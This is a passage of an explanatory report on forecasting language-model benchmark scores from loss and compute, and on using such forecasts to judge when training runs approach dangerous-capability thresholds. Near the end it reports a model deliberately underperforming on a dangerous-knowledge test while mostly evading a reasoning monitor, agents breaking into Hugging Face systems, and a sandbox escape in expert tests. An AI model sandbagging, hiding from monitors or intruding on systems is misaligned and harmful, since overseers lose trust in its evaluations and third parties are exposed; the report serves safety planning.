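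This forecast extrapolates to more compute and less help. The same calculation would give 20% if the estimate of β2 were 10% too low, and 7% if it were 10% too high. Hints therefore replace a curve that the data barely constrain with one that the data constrain well, provided the effect of help is as regular as the formula assumes.

### How accurate were the hinted forecasts?

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the Delphi models on GSM8K, and four families of released chat models on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. The median error of their hinted forecasts was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a plain sigmoid fitted to scores without hints. In the main tests, the average of the masking and truncation forecasts was more accurate than the plain sigmoid for the largest model in 17 of 19 cases. In the Qwen2.5 case where the plain sigmoid missed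 by 88 points, the hinted forecast missed by 3.0.

The researchers chose those main tests to include combinations of models and benchmarks where some but not all models scored zero. Hints should help most in these cases, so the plain sigmoid's 21-point error is not typical of direct fits in general.

Averaging the two hinted forecasts was also important. On Delphi, masking gave forecasts that were much too low over long distances, and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high. The average was good because these errors partly cancelled, which may not happen on another ladder. Truncation was weak because small models could not use the hints. Below 10^22 FLOPs, the Delphi models scored at most 12% even after seeing the whole solution without its final answer.

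Logit mixing worked better on Delphi because a teacher can raise the score of even a very weak model. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, it predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, even though that model had a thousand times more compute. Across nine choices of training models, the largest error was 6.6 points.

Those results depended on having several seeds at almost every compute budget. With one seed, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, not much below the 12 to 13 points of a plain direct fit. Each score came from at least 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, so sampling error in the answers was already small, and generating more answers from the same models would not have replaced the extra training runs.

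### What hints need

For every question, truncation and masking need a worked solution that does not reveal the final answer. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had frontier models write solutions, checked the answers, and had a model remove each final answer. They collected ten solutions per problem. A search for leaked answers found them in 4 of 600 AIME solutions and 2 of 1,760 Humanity's Last Exam solutions.

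Requiring worked solutions is less restrictive than requiring outside models, which Marin used to anchor its curve, because people could write solutions to problems that no model can solve. But writing them would take a lot of expert work, and some capabilities have no short worked solution.

Logit mixing also needs a teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the tested models. For Delphi, that was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the solution in its prompt. On Qwen2.5, mixing gave some smaller models higher scores than larger ones, because the teacher's logits more easily overrode the smaller models' less confident predictions. Rescaling the teacher's logits reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose that correction after seeing the problem.

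Some ways of making a test easier are not useful. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced a model's answer with the correct one with probability H. Accuracy then equals H + (1 − H) × the original accuracy, so two models that both score zero on the original test get identical scores at every value of H, and the easier tests don't show which is closer to solving the problems. Allowing more attempts per problem does distinguish such models. It usually improved on the plain sigmoid, but it was less accurate than the average of masking and truncation.

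### Continuous metrics and noise reduction

Developers can get a signal from weak models with less compute by measuring the probability the models give to a correct answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues group several papers under this approach, including *Signal and Noise* by Heineman and colleagues (2025). They note that such metrics are not the quantity the developer wants to predict. A forecaster still has to convert them to accuracy, and that step failed for Delphi on GSM8K.

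When Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy to several metrics, the choice of metric made little difference. For HellaSwag, the likelihood of the correct answer and the loss on C4 text both had an R² of 0.9997. For MMLU, the loss on different collections of text gave an R² between 0.97 and 0.98. But these figures describe fits to existing models that share one data mixture, which are weak evidence that a metric will work for other models. In forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the choice of loss changed the error on MMLU from 0.3 to 10.4 points.

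Other work, including *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measures the likelihood a model assigns to an expert's full solution. This takes very little compute because the model only reads the solution instead of writing its own. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a simple version of this by ranking seven weak models on each of two benchmarks. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. Ranking by loss on the solutions gave 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam. Ranking by two ordinary attempts per problem did as well on AIME.

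One attempt with a truncated solution was much more informative, ranking the models about as well as five ordinary attempts on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam. The models came from different developers and had almost equal scores, so they would be hard for any proxy to rank. A proxy that fails this ranking test could still follow a clear trend within one ladder.

Averaging reduces a different error, the random variation in the ladder's scores. Averaging n independent runs divides the standard deviation by √n, so using three seeds instead of one reduces it by about 42% but triples the compute. Averaging checkpoints from the end of one run requires no extra training, but it cannot remove differences between seeds.

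A developer can also drop the parts of a benchmark that contain mostly noise. When Krajewski and colleagues predicted a model's overall MMLU accuracy from its score on a single subject, R² was 0.99 for sociology and zero for professional law. Leaving out subjects like professional law would probably give a smoother trend. The forecast would then describe only the remaining subjects, and the developer should choose them before seeing how well each version of the benchmark predicts the target.

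### Grouping questions by difficulty

Reducing noise doesn't help if the fitted curve has the wrong shape. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, by Xu and colleagues, addresses this by grouping questions whose pass rates change with scale in similar ways.

Suppose an invented benchmark is half easy questions and half hard ones. Accuracy on each half follows a sigmoid in loss from 0 to 100%, with a steepness of 20 per nat and a midpoint at 2.4 nats for the easy half and 1.9 for the hard half. Across a ladder of models with losses from 2.4 to 2.2, total accuracy rises from 25% to 49%. A single sigmoid from 0 to 100% through those two points predicts 74% at a loss of 2.0, but the true accuracy is 56%, because models at that loss answer nearly all the easy questions correctly and few of the hard ones.

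Fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions would show that accuracy on the easy half has almost finished rising, but not necessarily when accuracy on the hard half will start to rise. At a loss of 2.2, a model is expected to answer only 0.25% of the hard questions correctly, or about one in 400. Grouping the questions corrects the shape of the curve but doesn't solve the problem of scores near zero, which hints might help with.

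Splitting a benchmark into groups of questions also requires more data, including the 100 attempts per question that Xu and colleagues used. On a 1,000-question test with 50% accuracy, the standard error of a single-attempt score is 1.6 points for the whole test but 3.5 points for each of five equal groups.

### Averaging over benchmarks

Forecasting the average of several benchmarks can be more precise than forecasting each one separately, but it doesn't show how a model will score on any particular benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their direct law to the average of ten benchmarks, after rescaling the multiple-choice scores to correct for guessing. The error on the larger models was 1.2 points. On the same scale, their separate forecasts for the ten benchmarks were off by about 2.2 points on average.

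Averaging roughly halved the error. It would have cut it to about a third if the ten errors had been independent, so they probably shared a direction. The average also left out GSM8K, which had the largest error of the twelve individual benchmarks.

A developer can use an accurate forecast of the average to judge general progress, but a 40-point jump on one of ten benchmarks raises the average by only 4 points. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to whether the next model can solve a particular kind of problem.

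### Comparing the methods

Each result in the table shows what a method improved on in its own test. The tests used different models, benchmarks and extrapolation distances, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Error it reduces | Result on held-out models | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit to compute | Errors from chaining two fits | 1.5 points, against 4.7 for a two-step sigmoid | A ladder above chance, with the target's data mixture and token ratio |
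| Learned predictor | Wrong shape or position of the accuracy curve | 2.0 points, against 3.6 for sigmoids given the true loss | Many past runs and the first 20% of the new one |
| Hints, all tests | Ladder scores near zero | Median of 4.3 points, against 21 without hints | A worked solution to every question; a teacher for logit mixing |
| Several seeds per budget | Differences between training runs | 3.3 points, against 10.2 with one seed (logit mixing, GSM8K) | Repeated small training runs |
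| Continuous metrics | Accuracy that shows no trend in small models | 0.3 to 10.4 points on MMLU, depending on the loss used | Access to probabilities and a reliable conversion to accuracy |
| Grouping by difficulty | One curve fitted to unlike questions | – | Many attempts per question and enough questions in each group |
| Averaging ten benchmarks | Errors that differ between benchmarks | 1.2 points, against about 2.2 for single benchmarks | Giving up the forecast for each benchmark |

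## What can such a forecast tell someone deciding whether to continue a training run?

A developer can use a loss forecast to estimate the probability that a model will pass a chosen benchmark score. If the forecast loss is far enough from the loss at which the curve reaches that score, this probability can be enough to decide whether to continue the run, even when the model's exact score is very uncertain. If the two losses are close, the forecast is mainly useful for showing that the developer should test the model soon. Developers' published risk assessments are based mostly on such tests.

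### The chance of crossing a threshold

Suppose a developer will add safeguards, or stop the run, if the finished model would score at least τ (tau) on some benchmark. Inverting the sigmoid gives the loss at which accuracy reaches this capability threshold:

L_τ = L0 + ln((a − τ)/(τ − c))/k

The model crosses the threshold if its final loss is below L_τ. If the error in the loss forecast is normal with a standard deviation of s, then

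chance of crossing = Φ((L_τ − forecast loss)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is 2.3% at z = −2, 50% at z = 0 and 97.7% at z = 2.

On the illustrative curve (L0 = 2.0, k = 20, accuracy from 0 to 100%), accuracy reaches the 80% threshold at a loss of L_τ = 1.931 nats. The table compares two forecasts, both with s = 0.04 nats, or about 2% of the loss.

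| | Far from the threshold | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast loss | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| Predicted accuracy | 27% | 73% |
| 80% range for accuracy | 12–51% | 49–88% |
| Chance of scoring 80% or more | 0.14% | 31% |

The forecast of 2.05 nearly rules out a crossing, while the forecast of 1.95 leaves it uncertain, even though the two are equally imprecise, with accuracy ranges 39 points wide.

The amplification factor does not appear in the formula, so a steeper curve changes the chance of crossing only by moving L_τ, even though it also widens the accuracy range. With k = 40, L_τ would be 1.965, and the chance of crossing for the forecast of 2.05 would rise to 1.7%.

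Very small probabilities also depend on the assumed shape of the error distribution. With a logistic distribution of the same standard deviation, the 0.14% becomes 0.45%. A forecaster with only a few past errors can't tell these two shapes apart.

### How the chance changes during training

Forecasts usually improve as a run proceeds. By the earlier rough estimate, a forecast made a fifth of the way through is off by about 1% of the loss, which is 0.02 nats here. The next table shows the chance of crossing for four values of s.

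| s (nats) | Forecast of 1.95 | Forecast of 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 31% | 61% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 86% |
| 0.005 | below 0.01% | 98% |

If the forecast stays at 1.95, the chance of crossing falls towards zero as s shrinks, but the forecast will probably move. When s falls from 0.04 to 0.02, a well-calibrated forecast shifts with a standard deviation of √(0.04² − 0.02²), or about 0.035 nats. A drop from 1.95 to 1.92 would therefore be ordinary and would raise the chance from 31% to 70%.

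So a developer who starts with a 31% chance can't count on better forecasts to be reassuring, because in about three of every ten such runs the chance will climb to nearly 100%.

### Missed crossings and false alarms

Whether 31% is high enough to act on depends on the costs of being wrong. Let M be the cost of a missed crossing and F the cost of a false alarm, each compared with having made the right choice. Acting has the lower expected cost when

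chance of crossing > F/(F + M)

If a pause is a tenth as bad as a missed crossing, the developer should pause when the chance of a crossing is above 9%. If an extra round of tests is a thousandth as bad, the developer should run it when the chance is above 0.1%. The forecast of 1.95 justifies both actions, while the forecast of 2.05 justifies only the tests, and only narrowly.

Nobody can estimate M well for a dangerous capability, but developers have some idea of F. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened security after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and after early signs that a new model might be dangerous. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest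 planned run on hold for longer. The new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitored. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A model that crosses a capability threshold unnoticed can do harm before release, because it can act through its tools while it is still in training or testing. Unlike a test of the finished model, a forecast can come early enough for the developer to secure the training environment before the model reaches the threshold.

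### If the curve is uncertain too

So far only the loss has been uncertain, but an error in the midpoint L0 matters just as much. If L0 is also uncertain by 0.04 nats, independently of the loss, the combined standard deviation is 0.057. The chance rises from 31% to 37% for the forecast of 1.95, and from 0.14% to 1.7%, about twelve times as high, for the forecast of 2.05. Ignoring the curve's uncertainty therefore understates the chance by the largest factor when the forecast looks safe.

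Uncertainty about L0 also limits how much a better loss forecast can help. If s falls to 0.005 but L0 is still uncertain by 0.04, a forecast of 1.95 leaves a 32% chance of crossing, compared with less than 0.01% if L0 were known exactly. The developer would then learn more by running the benchmark on the latest checkpoint, which directly reduces the uncertainty about the curve.

Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that better scaling laws could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. Their GSM8K forecasts for Delphi show how a bad curve can hide such a threshold. If 20% accuracy had been the danger threshold, their best hinted forecast would have correctly predicted that the largest model would cross it, but their plain sigmoid would not have, because it predicted an accuracy of about 13%.

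### What post-training can add

A pretraining loss describes the base model. Developers then post-train that model, using methods such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and often give it tools. These steps can raise benchmark scores a great deal without further pretraining.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied thousands of post-trained models with known or estimated pretraining compute. For six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, which they treat as the score that good post-training can reach. At 10^24 FLOPs, the fitted score was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH (competition maths questions).

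Base models already scored close to this boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on IFEval and MATH. A forecast for a base model therefore predicts the final product's knowledge much better than its reasoning.

The boundary for maths also moved over time. In a separate fit by model size, the 98th percentile for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the earliest date to 94% at the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. These comparisons hold the number of parameters fixed but not the compute, so some of the rise may come from longer pretraining. The percentages are also fitted values at the two ends of the date range, where such fits tend to be least reliable. Even so, the 91-point rise in maths is too large to ignore in a forecast.

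Suppose post-training raises a model's accuracy in the illustrative example from 20% to 80%. This is equivalent to lowering its loss by 0.139 nats, more than three times the s of 0.04. If every model on the curve gained the equivalent of the same loss reduction, L_τ would rise from 1.931 to 2.069. For the forecast of 2.05, a developer who used the base-model curve would have dismissed the risk because it put the chance of crossing at 0.14%, when the chance after post-training would be 69%.

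Forecasting the boundary itself may avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary rose much more consistently with compute than base models' scores did. They fitted it by penalising scores above the curve 49 times as heavily as scores below it, which suits a developer for whom a missed crossing is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Such a developer should act when the 98th percentile of the forecast accuracy is above the threshold.

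On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin allows up to 4% of models to exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended. The researchers tested the boundary only within the range of compute they had used to fit it, so the result doesn't show that the boundary would hold for a larger model than any in the data.

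### A benchmark score and a dangerous capability

The calculation treats τ as the point where danger starts, but developers can only choose benchmarks that seem related to the capability they worry about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's current flagship model, shows how loose that relation is. To judge whether Astra could help a novice create a biological threat, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, each with an "indicative" threshold based on human experts' scores.

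Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability as a precaution. OpenAI added that studies in real laboratories might change that conclusion, and that two of the tests may now be too easy to be informative.

Whether Astra reached the 80% threshold on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63%, but counting its many refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. A loss forecast can't predict how often a model will refuse, so a forecaster would have to predict the refusal-adjusted score instead.

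Measured scores can also be too low because the tester hasn't found the best way to use the model. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since other prompts, further training or longer attempts might reveal more capability. A model might also get questions wrong on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong.

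An earlier forecast could serve as a check here if it were precise enough, because a score far below it would be suspicious. A shortfall of 16 points would stand out on a curve as flat as the one for MMLU, but it would prove little near the midpoint of the illustrative curve.

### What developers' policies ask for

The large developers have written policies for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed processes for forecasting catastrophic risks, as well as tracking, evaluating and protecting against them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the next version as a process for tracking and preparing for advanced capabilities. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that version has almost nothing on evaluations, so the best evidence of the company's practice is in its system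 cards. Astra's capability assessment consists of benchmarks and expert tests of the trained model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, also relies on tests. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months on the company's released models and some internal ones. Each report must include capability and alignment evaluations for every model it covers, but the required contents don't include a forecast for a planned run. The policy does look ahead in one place. If Anthropic "will imminently develop" a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The policy doesn't specify how the company would know that such a model was imminent. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version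 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy depended more on predictions. The first called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to give testers warning before a model with six times the compute reached a dangerous level. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had used observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

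The illustrative curve shows why a buffer is hard to set. With the earlier round numbers, six times as much compute lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.93 nats and raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. A developer worried about 80% would need to set the warning threshold at 50%, and could work that out only by knowing the curve. Anthropic faced a similar problem in version 2.2, which let it release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

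*Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes a developer's promise to develop scaling laws that forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed certain benchmark scores. These thresholds are deliberately low because benchmarks are only a rough proxy for risky capabilities.

### GPT-6 Astra

A developer can act before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI based its decisions on tests of the model and the judgement of experts, and it mentions no loss forecast.

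In its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. No benchmark score corresponds to this definition, so there is no value of τ to use in the formula.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and gave no probability. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. Acting on a risk that one can't rule out makes sense when failing to notice that a model has reached the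 level would be far worse than a false alarm.

In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and also found two unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

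OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. If the company had waited for that conclusion before acting, the stricter controls would have started 25 days later than they did.
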